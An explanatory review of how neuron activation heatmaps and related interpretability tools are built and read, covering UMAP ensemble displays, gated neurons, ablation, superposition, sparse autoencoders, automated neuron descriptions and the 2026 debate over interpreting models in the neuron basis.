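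The ensemble displays proposed in August 2026 combine many runs in one picture. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* measured how much UMAP maps of 31 datasets changed across up to 1,000 runs per dataset. The amount of change varied greatly between datasets, and in one, even the number of visible clusters differed from run to run.

The study tried five ways to show this variation:

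- a map of each point's median position, coloured by how much the point moves
- a row of maps ranging from typical to unusual
- an ellipse around each point's average position, showing where it lands in different runs
- lines that trace each point's movement from run to run
- a density map of all the runs together

The ellipses help a reader judge whether a point really belongs to a cluster. In one example using human movement data, two clusters had small ellipses, but some points between them had very large ones, so the positions of those points on any single map meant little.

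Repeating the runs does not catch every error. When the researchers mapped a random cloud of points with no clusters, UMAP drew almost the same dense and sparse patches every time. The patches came from chance irregularities in the data. To expose such patterns, the researchers added random noise to the data before each run. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns without much effect on the maps' quality scores. The researchers have not yet tested whether any of the five displays helps people interpret a map correctly.

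## How neuron activation heatmaps are made and read

A neuron's activation is a single number per token, so a program can colour each token by that number directly, without first reducing a long vector to two dimensions as an embedding map does. What a reader learns from the heatmap depends on how its maker chose the neuron and the text, and on what the number measures.

### From plotted units to coloured text

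Researchers examined single units of language networks long before transformers. In *Finding Structure in Time*, Elman (1990) trained a small recurrent network to predict the next digit in a series of 0s and 1s. Every third digit was 1 if the two before it differed and 0 if they were the same. The network had two hidden units, which are similar to today's neurons. One was highly active when the recent digits were identical and the other when they alternated.

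In a 1991 paper, Elman trained a network with 70 hidden units on artificial sentences such as "boy who boys chase chases boy". He used PCA to plot the network's state after each word, because individual units might not correspond to meaningful properties. The second principal component, a combination of the units, indicated whether the main subject was singular or plural.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. An LSTM has memory cells whose values carry over from one character to the next. The researchers scaled each value to between −1 and 1 and coloured the characters from red to blue to show it. One cell started each line with a high value that fell with every character until the line ended. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments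 or the brackets after an "if" in the code. The quotation cell worked over stretches of about 230 characters, although training had passed errors back over only 100 characters.

Karpathy estimated that about 5% of cells had an interpretable pattern, so the published pictures show that some cells are readable, not that the whole network is. The pictures also do not show how these cells affect the output. The network predicted line breaks better than a model limited to the previous 20 characters, so it must have kept track of line length somehow, but Karpathy and colleagues did not test whether it relied on the line-length cell to do so.

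In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) changed a unit's value to see what happened. They had trained an LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, without sentiment labels. Using one unit alone, they classified 92.30% of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% using all 4,096. When they coloured reviews by this unit's value, praise appeared green and complaints red.

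The researchers then held the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated new reviews. The reviews were positive at 1 and negative at −1, though some of the negative ones also contained praise, such as "Great little item". The classification result shows that the unit contains information about sentiment, and the second experiment shows that the unit can influence the output. The second experiment does not show how much the unit matters in ordinary use, because fixing the unit at an extreme for every character changes it more than normal text would. The coloured examples may also look clearer than usual, since Radford and colleagues drew them from 100 reviews with high contrast.

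### How researchers make a heatmap today

Current heatmaps mostly show neurons in a transformer's MLP blocks. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a large collection of texts.
2. Record the neuron's activation on every token.
3. Keep the passages that contain the highest activations.
4. Colour the tokens in those passages by activation.

Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, did this for OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They used 45,734 texts of up to 1,024 tokens each, about 20 million tokens altogether. Recording the activations took about five days on one graphics processor. Their tool keeps 16 texts for each list and includes each text only once, so a repetitive document that activates the neuron strongly in several places cannot fill the list. Neuroscope, a 2022 website that inspired their tool, keeps the 20 strongest passages of 1,024 tokens for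 each neuron, according to *DeepDecipher* (2023).

As with saliency scores, the colours depend on the scaling, so a neuron that peaks at 0.5 can look as dark as one that peaks at 10.

### What the strongest examples leave out

Sixteen tokens out of 20 million is less than one in a million, and those sixteen may not be typical. Suppose a neuron has an activation of about 6 on 100 tokens, all names of soups, and about 2 on 200,000 other tokens, mostly words of praise. (These numbers are invented, as are any others in this section that don't come from a named study.) The top 16 examples would all be names of soups, so someone who saw only those would call it a soup neuron. But the soup names contribute about 600 to the neuron's total activation, while the other tokens contribute about 400,000, which is over 99% of the total.

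Sampling from the whole range of activations shows what else the neuron responds to. A program sorts the recorded activations, divides them into bands and picks passages at random from each band. Gerstner and Schütze describe a viewer from OpenAI that does this, with bands such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%. For the invented neuron, the top 0.1% contains 20,000 tokens, nearly all of them words of praise. A random sample of 16 from that band has about an 8% chance of including a soup example. Showing the strongest examples alongside random samples would reveal both patterns.

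Passages from the bottom band are also useful because they can include mentions of soup on which the neuron did not fire, which a list of strong activations leaves out.

The strongest examples also depend on the text collection. If the model ran only on novels, the strongest examples for a neuron that responds to medical abbreviations might be initials or Roman numerals. A reader should therefore know which texts the model processed and how the program picked the passages.

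### Gated neurons

The neuron in the first section had one list of input weights. Many newer models, including Llama and OLMo, use gated neurons, which have two. Multiplying each list by the hidden state h gives two numbers, the gate and the input:

gate = h · k₁

input = h · k₂

activation = SiLU(gate) × input

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

SiLU, also called Swish, is close to z when z is large and positive, and close to zero when z is very negative. In between, it dips to a minimum of about −0.28. Google's Gemma models use a similar function instead.

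Because the activation is the product of SiLU(gate) and the input, very different gate and input values can produce the same activation. A gate of 1 (SiLU 0.731) and an input of 1.63 give an activation of 1.19, as do a gate of −2 (SiLU −0.238) and an input of −5. An ordinary heatmap shows the two tokens in the same colour, although the gate and input are both positive for one and both negative for the other.

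A list of the strongest examples will usually contain only one of these cases. When the gate is negative, the activation is at most 0.28 times the size of the input, so an input of −5 gives at most 1.4. When the gate and the input are both 5, the activation is about 24.8.

GLUScope therefore keeps a separate list for each combination of signs. Gerstner and Schütze demonstrate it on a neuron in OLMo's last layer whose output weights closely match the word "again". A positive activation makes "again" more likely as the next word, and a negative one makes it less likely.

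| Gate | Input | Activation | Pattern in the strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive | None obvious |
| Positive | Negative | Negative | Next word is usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "later" |
| Negative | Positive | Negative | None obvious |
| Negative | Negative | Positive | "Again" is the next word or would fit |

The clearest pattern is in the last row, where the neuron often fires on "once", for example, and "again" frequently follows. Activations in that row never exceeded 1.58, while those with a positive gate and a positive input reached 3.48. The ordinary method would have shown only these stronger activations, such as one on "door" where the next word is "often".

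The weights alone were also misleading. The gate was positive and the input negative in 67.7% of activations, although Gerstner and Schütze had expected the two to have the same sign most of the time because the neuron's two lists of input weights are very similar. They see no obvious connection between "again" and the adverbs in those examples. The neuron may make "again" less likely where another adverb fits better.

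This example covers a single neuron, picked to demonstrate the tool, and two of its four lists remained unreadable. It shows that ordinary heatmaps can hide a clear pattern in a gated neuron, but not how often they do.

### Activation, contribution and effect

To find out whether a neuron's activation mattered for an output, researchers can calculate two other quantities.

The first is the neuron's direct contribution to a logit, the part that does not pass through any later layer. With v for the neuron's output weights and u for the output's column in the model's final table, it is

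direct contribution = activation × (v · u)

Most transformers rescale the hidden state before this last multiplication, so an actual calculation has to include that rescaling too. The formula applies only at the last token. A neuron that fires on an earlier word can affect the output only if an attention block carries the information forward.

The second quantity is the effect of switching the neuron off, a form of ablation:

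effect = logit with the neuron − logit with its activation set to zero

This includes everything that later layers do with the neuron's output. The table shows four invented neurons at the word "good" in "The service was not good", along with the logit for "negative".

| Neuron | Activation | Direct contribution | Effect of switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
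| C | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Neuron A, from the first section, has output weights of (−0.1, 0.3, 0.2). If the column for "negative" is (0.5, 0.1, 0.1), then v · u = −0.05 + 0.03 + 0.02 = 0. Neuron A therefore adds nothing to the logit, although it has the darkest colour of the four. Neuron B is almost white, but its output weights are (2, 1, 1), so v · u is 1.2 and it adds 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36. Both neurons are in the last layer, so no later layer can change the result, and switching them off removes only their direct contribution.

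C and D are in an earlier layer. C adds 0.50 directly to the logit, but it also keeps a later neuron at zero. When C is off, that later neuron fires and adds 0.40, so the logit falls by only 0.10. D adds nothing directly, but a later neuron that adds 0.80 fires only when D does.

As with saliency scores, the difference between two logits is often a better target, because a neuron that adds 0.5 to both leaves the probabilities unchanged.

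If a neuron's activation is about 2.0 on nearly every token, setting it to zero produces hidden states that the later layers have rarely processed, the same problem that deleting words causes. Researchers can replace the activation with its average instead, but then they measure the effect of the neuron departing from its usual value.

### What the main tools display

Tools for inspecting neurons differ in which of these quantities they show and in whether the user starts from a neuron or a prediction. Ecco, a library for older models such as GPT-2 and BERT, colours text by the activity of groups of neurons, which it forms with non-negative matrix factorization (Alammar, 2021). Suppose one neuron has activations of 4, 0 and 2 on three tokens and another has 2, 0 and 1. The pattern (2, 0, 1) describes both, multiplied by 2 for the first neuron and by 1 for the second. Real activations fit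 such patterns only approximately, but the method can summarize 18,432 neurons with ten patterns, called factors.

Alammar applied the method to the first layer's activations on a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. One factor seemed to respond to pronouns, while others covered the beginning, middle or end of the passage. The method works only on numbers that are zero or higher, so it would need some adjustment for gated neurons, whose activations are often strongly negative. Alammar recommends using such pictures as a starting point for hypotheses that researchers can test.

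Ecco can colour text by saliency score as well as by neuron activation. In both views a darker background means a higher number, so screenshots of the two are easy to confuse.

The LM Transparency Tool starts from a prediction and works backwards, drawing a graph of the hidden states and blocks that contributed most to it. Clicking on an MLP block shows the neurons that contributed most at that point. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, contrast this with earlier tools that list the most strongly activated neurons. They argue that because many parts of a model are dormant on any given text, it makes sense to examine a part only where it matters. The tool also applies the model's output table to what a neuron adds and lists the words that the neuron promotes or suppresses.

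In this tool, a neuron's contribution is its share of the change to a hidden state, not its direct contribution to a logit or the effect of switching it off. Tufanov and colleagues say their approach is about 100 times faster than typical methods that replace parts of the model and run it again. However, it only estimates importance, so the user still has to test the estimate.

*LM-Debugger* (2022) lets users see which MLP neurons are most active for a prediction and which words those neurons promote. Users can then change the activations and see how the prediction shifts.

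Neuronpedia is a large website mainly for learned features, which are directions in a model's activations found by training a second model. It displays them much like neurons, with coloured passages.

| Tool | What it shows | Quantity behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscope | The 20 strongest passages for a neuron | Activation |
| OpenAI's viewer | Passages from several bands of activation | Activation |
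| GLUScope | The 16 strongest texts for each combination of signs | Gate, input and activation |
| Ecco | Text coloured by groups of neurons | Activation |
| LM-Debugger | Active neurons for one prediction and the words they promote | Activation and output weights, which users can test by changing activations |
| LM Transparency Tool | Neurons that contributed most to one step of a prediction | Contribution to the hidden state |
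| Neuronpedia | Passages for a learned feature | Activation of the feature |

These tools are mostly for researchers. *LSTMVis* (2016), which introduced an early interactive tool for recurrent networks, distinguished architects, who design models, and trainers, who work with the data, from end users, who only consider whether the output is coherent. Gerstner and Schütze likewise intend GLUScope for interpretability researchers. Other people are more likely to see a picture someone else selected from one of these tools than to use the tool themselves.

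### Why attention heads need a different display

An attention block consists of several heads, each with its own attention weights. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a neuron has 1,000 activations, but a head has 500,500 weights, one for each pairing of a token with itself or an earlier token.

A head's output also varies more than a neuron's, which is always a multiple of the same vector. A head can add very different vectors depending on which tokens it takes information from. To understand a head, a reader needs to know both where the information comes from and what the head copies.

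*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from Anthropic that starts with something like a neuron heatmap. It colours each token by the largest weight that an attention head gives to any token from that position. If the weights at a token are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.85, the colour represents 0.85. The colour does not show which token received that weight, so the user points at the coloured token to see where the head attends. Other views plot the head's internal vectors with PCA or break a weight down into learned features. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced in June 2026 that Neuronpedia had added the tool for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

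The LM Transparency Tool shows a map of contributions next to the attention weights, because a large attention weight does not mean a large effect. The weights at each position always add up to 1, even for a head that hardly matters, while the contributions add up to the head's importance at that step. In a head with an importance of 0.02, even a token with a weight of 0.9 contributes very little.

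Luger and colleagues used HeadVis on Claude Haiku 3.5. They found that one head, which they already knew measured line width, also connected the parts of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and the parts of years, which the model splits into tokens such as "1" and "776". PCA separated the three functions into clusters, though the researchers treat such a map only as a source of hypotheses. When they tried different years in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had not seen in the example passages.

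Another head showed that the visible words can be misleading. Its examples often involved places and people, but the connections between them were hard to explain. The researchers wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city.

In one of the original examples, the same head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. When they substituted each of 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The head was responding to information in the hidden state at "a", which a reader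 could not have guessed from the coloured word.

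## Whether a neuron's heatmap reveals what the neuron does

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the same neurons' strongest examples in several text collections and found a different, equally clear pattern in each. A neuron whose strongest examples in one collection all ask about song lyrics therefore may not be a song neuron.

### One neuron, several meanings

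The researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that most activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the strongest examples from the website Quora were questions about what a song meant. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In those from novels, a character took a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a case or pocket.

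These "neurons" were the 768 entries of the classification token's final hidden state, not MLP neurons, so each sentence had one value per neuron. The examples were still chosen in the same way as for an ordinary heatmap.

Pairs of annotators then noted any pattern in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Some sets came from a random direction, a mixture of all 768 entries with random weights.

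| How the ten sentences were chosen | Both people saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest values of one neuron | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest values along a random direction | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| At random | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in the top examples doesn't show that the neuron is a special unit of the model. Neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

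For example, suppose the hidden states have two entries, and the neuron is the first. Quora questions about songs lie near (3, 5) and other Quora questions near (1, 4), while Wikipedia sentences with dates lie near (3, −5) and other Wikipedia sentences near (1, −4). The neuron's top examples are then about songs in Quora and contain dates in Wikipedia. Each list looks consistent because similar sentences have similar vectors, but the neuron represents neither songs nor dates. BERT's vectors were also separated by collection, since a simple classifier could tell the four collections apart with high accuracy.

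Unusual sentences also appeared in many lists. The 1% of Quora sentences farthest from the others made up 48% of the top examples, and a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But leaving out these sentences did not remove the illusion. The annotators also contributed to the illusion. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets.

Some meanings did hold in all four collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether a word became steadily more or less common as a neuron's value rose. This was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in any single collection, but only 1.9% in all four. By chance, about 1.7% of pairs would pass in one collection and almost none in all four. The researchers recommend testing any interpretation on several collections.

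### Superposition and learned features

A polysemantic neuron responds to several things that seem unrelated. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars. For years, the main explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction instead of its own neuron.

Suppose two neurons have to represent three topics, with these invented activations:

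| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | 1 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tax | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect soup, a later part of the network can multiply each activation by the matching number in soup's row and add up the results. This gives 1 for a text about soup and −0.5 for a text about music or tax. Setting negative numbers to zero leaves 1 for soup and 0 for the other two, so the network can recognize soup without a soup neuron. But if a text is about both music and tax, the activations add up to (−1, 0), and the result for each topic is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together. A network with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that hardly interfere with one another.

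In this example, a heatmap of neuron 2 would show music in one colour and tax in the other, and a reader might find no connection between them. But Chan (2024) points out in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* that polysemantic neurons are not proof of superposition. If soup has the direction (0.7, 0.7) and music has (0.7, −0.7), neuron 1 responds to both, even though there are no more features than neurons.

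Researchers tried to recover the hidden directions by training a second model, usually a sparse autoencoder. It approximates a hidden state h as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a learned direction, each f says how strongly that learned feature is active, and b is a constant. Training makes the approximation close while keeping most of the f values at zero. There can be many more features than entries in h. With 64 times as many, a hidden state of 512 entries would have 32,768 features, of which perhaps 32 are active on any token. The heatmaps on Neuronpedia show the values of f.

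Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes two results from 2023 that made neurons look like the wrong thing to study. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer language model, a rater scored neurons on a scale up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it, while the median learned feature scored 12. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

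### How a model writes and scores a description

The OpenAI project asked GPT-4 to describe the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, because there were far too many for people to read. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, used a cheaper version of the method on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters:

1. They ran the model on chat conversations and web pages and collected each neuron's strongest examples, with separate lists for positive and negative activations.
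2. A language model read 10 to 20 of these examples, with the strongly activated tokens marked, and wrote a description. It did this 25 times with different selections of examples.
3. Another language model, the simulator, received a description and some new passages. It predicted the neuron's activation on every token as a number from 0 to 10.
4. The score of a description was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The researchers kept the description with the highest score.

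Descriptions of the same neuron can differ greatly in quality. For one neuron, the description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

Choi and colleagues described all 458,752 neurons for about five cents each. On a sample of 100, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. With a simulator that had not been trained for the task, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The ranking stayed the same, but a score of 0.6 can't be interpreted without knowing which simulator produced it. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) make a related criticism in their survey of such methods, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that a high score may come from a good description or from the simulator's own skill at matching patterns.

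### What a high score can miss

A simulator can score a high correlation by predicting the large activations well, even if it misses smaller ones. For example, if a neuron's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, the correlation is 0.97, although the simulator missed one of the two tokens on which the neuron fired.

The choice of test passages makes this worse. Choi and colleagues scored each description on 20 of the neuron's strongest examples and five random passages. They acknowledge that the descriptions therefore don't cover a neuron's full behaviour, and sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to explain depended on weaker activations.

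A description can also be too broad and still score well. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" and a description that says "2000 and 2001". The OpenAI project scored descriptions on five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If 1% of passages contain "2001", the five random ones have only about a 5% chance of exposing the mistake.

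Huang and colleagues wrote sentences to test neuron descriptions from the OpenAI project. They sampled 300 of the neurons whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in that project, a group of about 1,700 by their count and 1,000 by Feldhus and Kopf's. A neuron fired 64% of the time when a sentence contained something that fitted its description, and the text fitted the description 50% of the time when the neuron fired. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired for "Wednesday" in one sentence but not for "Thursday" in another, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Within the sample, descriptions with higher original scores did not do better on this test.

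The test was strict because any activation above zero counted as firing. A description that covers only the strong activations would score badly, even if the weak ones hardly affect the model.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the described neurons did what their descriptions implied. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If some neurons encode the year, giving them the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions changed the answer about as often as neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations closely followed the concept in the test sentences changed it far more often, but hundreds of them had to be changed, and the researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

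The wording of a neuron's description can also be a problem for someone who did not build the model. More than 30% of the OpenAI project's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. The description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" does not make clear whether the neuron fires on question marks.

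Some newer methods give a polysemantic neuron several short descriptions instead of a single vague one. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses AI agents to break a broad description into separate parts, group related parts, and revise each one after checking it against the neuron's activations.

### Learned features in random networks

Learned features usually get better descriptions than neurons, but good descriptions do not prove that a model learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on ordinary language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and on copies with random weights.

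For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 features. The researchers then marked tokens in new passages and asked the language model to judge from the description whether the marks were in the right places. The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so that the same word never had the same embedding twice, and the scores fell to about chance.

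The control suggests that readable features can come from structure in the input. Even in a random network, the word "soup" has roughly the same effect each time it appears, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. Heap and colleagues show with small artificial networks that random layers can preserve such structure and may even sharpen it.

They did find a difference when they used entropy to measure how many different tokens activated each feature. This is the H in t-SNE's perplexity formula, with p as each token's share of the feature's total activation. A feature that fires only on "soup" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on four tokens has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later features stand for broader ideas. In the random networks it stayed low, so their features mostly matched single tokens.

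Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score can't show that learned features in trained models are meaningful, not that the features are meaningless. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites this study and warns that even experiments that alter a network's internals can yield plausible explanations when the network is random.

### The return to neurons

Opinion began to turn back towards neurons in 2026. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers tracing a model's behaviour need no more neurons than learned features. The larger dispute started when Cammarata argued, in an essay published by the company Goodfire, that the field gave up on neurons because it misread its early evidence.

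Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Whether a neuron appears to have one function or several depends largely on what counts as one function. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later in training "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples might call this neuron polysemantic. Cammarata calls the pattern recursive generalization and believes it accounts for most of the neurons that still look polysemantic.

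In other cases, the tools made a neuron seem to have unrelated functions. One such neuron, for the *Titanic*, often fired just before the word "boat", but the tool missed this because it covered only earlier words. Weak activations add related topics, such as other voyages and steam engines, so the estimate changes with the cut-off. Cammarata warns against treating 90% as a precise figure and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

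Cammarata also trained versions of an image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smaller ones had broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will instead put unrelated things together. In the model's last layer, where almost no neurons had been readable, 99% to 100% became easy to interpret after he changed the model's design but kept its size and training data the same.

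The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things. The 2023 figure came from an older model and from descriptions based on the examples that activated each neuron most strongly. Cammarata's estimate comes from closer study of a newer model, and he is more willing to see a connection between a neuron's examples. People can easily find such connections, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did for random directions, so it would help to know how many random directions would pass the same audit. But part of the increase is probably real. In 2024, Choi and colleagues had already found typical scores of 0.5 or more in many layers of Llama, compared with close to 0 in the OpenAI project.

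### Testing the neurons of one model

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published more systematic evidence on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. The MLP blocks in such a model contain many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

They first tested how many activations the model needs. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2.00, for example, would rise to about 2.06, and the typical probability of the correct token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top 3% and bottom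 3% of its activations.

To find out what each neuron did, Tigges and colleagues next traced which earlier neurons made it fire and which later neurons used its output, rather than judging only whether the texts in its heatmap resembled one another. They then grouped firings with similar connections into modes. For example, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others, although they acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

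Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection:** A judge model used the description to tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- **Simulation:** The researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This recovered 73% of the damage that the test could have restored. If the most that any prediction could undo was a rise of 0.0100 in the loss, the descriptions undid 0.0073.
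- **Writing new text:** A model used the description to write passages that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative of the three because it connects the description to the model's output, whereas the 2023 scores measured only whether a description matched the activations. The 95% detection score is less impressive than it sounds because random text seldom resembles a neuron's examples. The description "years" would separate passages about 2000 from most random passages even if the neuron never fired on 2001. Testing with near misses, as Huang and colleagues did, would be harder.

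### Looking at what a neuron adds

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at a neuron's contribution to the output as well as the texts on which it fires.

The formula for a neuron's direct contribution, activation × (v · u), leaves out anything that later layers do. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a method from Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It can be written as

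average contribution ≈ activation × (Jv · u)

where J is a matrix that describes how a small change at this layer alters the final hidden state, averaged over many texts. As before, v stands for the neuron's output weights and u for an output word's column in the final table. The words with the highest values are those that the neuron tends to promote.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 promotes "John" both in a text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a text about the writer of the fourth Gospel. These two examples would look unrelated in a heatmap. The neuron's automatic description in Choi and colleagues' database does not contain the name because it was based on when the neuron fires, not on what it promotes.

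Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. These findings, from a different group using a different method, support Goodfire's view, but they describe what a neuron adds and don't show when it will fire. The John neuron, for example, fires in two unrelated situations but adds one concept in both.

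### Objections

Tigges and colleagues measured how few activations a model needs, but they tested only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 28 November, repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It counted the neurons each model had to keep to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The table shows the families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token.

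| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The post also questions the 92.2% figure. Goodfire's model has a shared expert that is active on every token, and the test left it untouched. With the shared expert included, Goodfire's rule kept about 18% of the model's active neurons, not 7.8%. Keeping 12% would be enough if the program ranked all the neurons together.

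An expert's neurons can also look selective simply because the router sends them similar tokens. When inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with K-means instead of the router in two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Goodfire's model may differ because its router depends less on the token itself, and inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on it.

These numbers show that reading the neurons one by one will not give a person an overview of what a large model is doing on even a single token. Each neuron may still be easy to read, since a model could need 286,000 neurons that each have one clear job. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of Cammarata's 90%.

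testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, another LessWrong post, asks which texts Goodfire used. The post argues that people want to understand neurons mainly to explain and anticipate unexpected behaviour, and ordinary text contains little of that. It suggests testing the methods on new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, on gibberish, on strings known to make models behave strangely, and on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

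Average loss barely reflects rare errors, even severe ones. Suppose removing the weak activations does no harm on ordinary tokens but raises the loss by 5, a disastrous error, on one token in 10,000. The average would rise by only 0.0005. An interpretation of a neuron might also fail unnoticed, as "song neuron" did until Bolukbasi and colleagues tested the neuron on Wikipedia text.

People who disagree about superposition may partly be talking about different parts of the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the hidden states, which have to carry information between all the layers, but not in the neurons. One reason is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If Linsefors is right, neurons could be readable even though the entries of a hidden state, like those in the BERT study, are not.

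### From a readable neuron to an explained decision

Researchers on both sides of the dispute accept that a model depends mostly on a minority of its activations at any moment. Cammarata, like Choi and colleagues, finds that weak activations can change how we interpret a neuron. Naming a neuron from a single list of its strongest examples also has little support left. The new studies that defend interpreting neurons also rely on connections, outputs and experiments.

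Even a correct name for a neuron does not explain the model's decision. In the review "The service was not good", a neuron that detects praise might fire at "good" even though the model labelled the review negative. Choi and colleagues say that their descriptions cover what a model represents, not how it reaches a decision. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. Someone who saw that name next to an answer could easily invent a religious reason for the answer.

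A decision can also depend on many neurons at once. Suppose 100 neurons each raise the logit for "negative" by 0.05 relative to "positive", and 50 neurons each lower it by 0.05. The net difference is 2.5, which gives "negative" a probability of 0.924. Switching off any one of the first 100 would lower this only to 0.921, so no single heatmap would explain the label, even if all 150 were clear.

Shone and Dunlap similarly found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. An explanation therefore has to show how the neurons work together, and researchers have to test it by changing the whole group.

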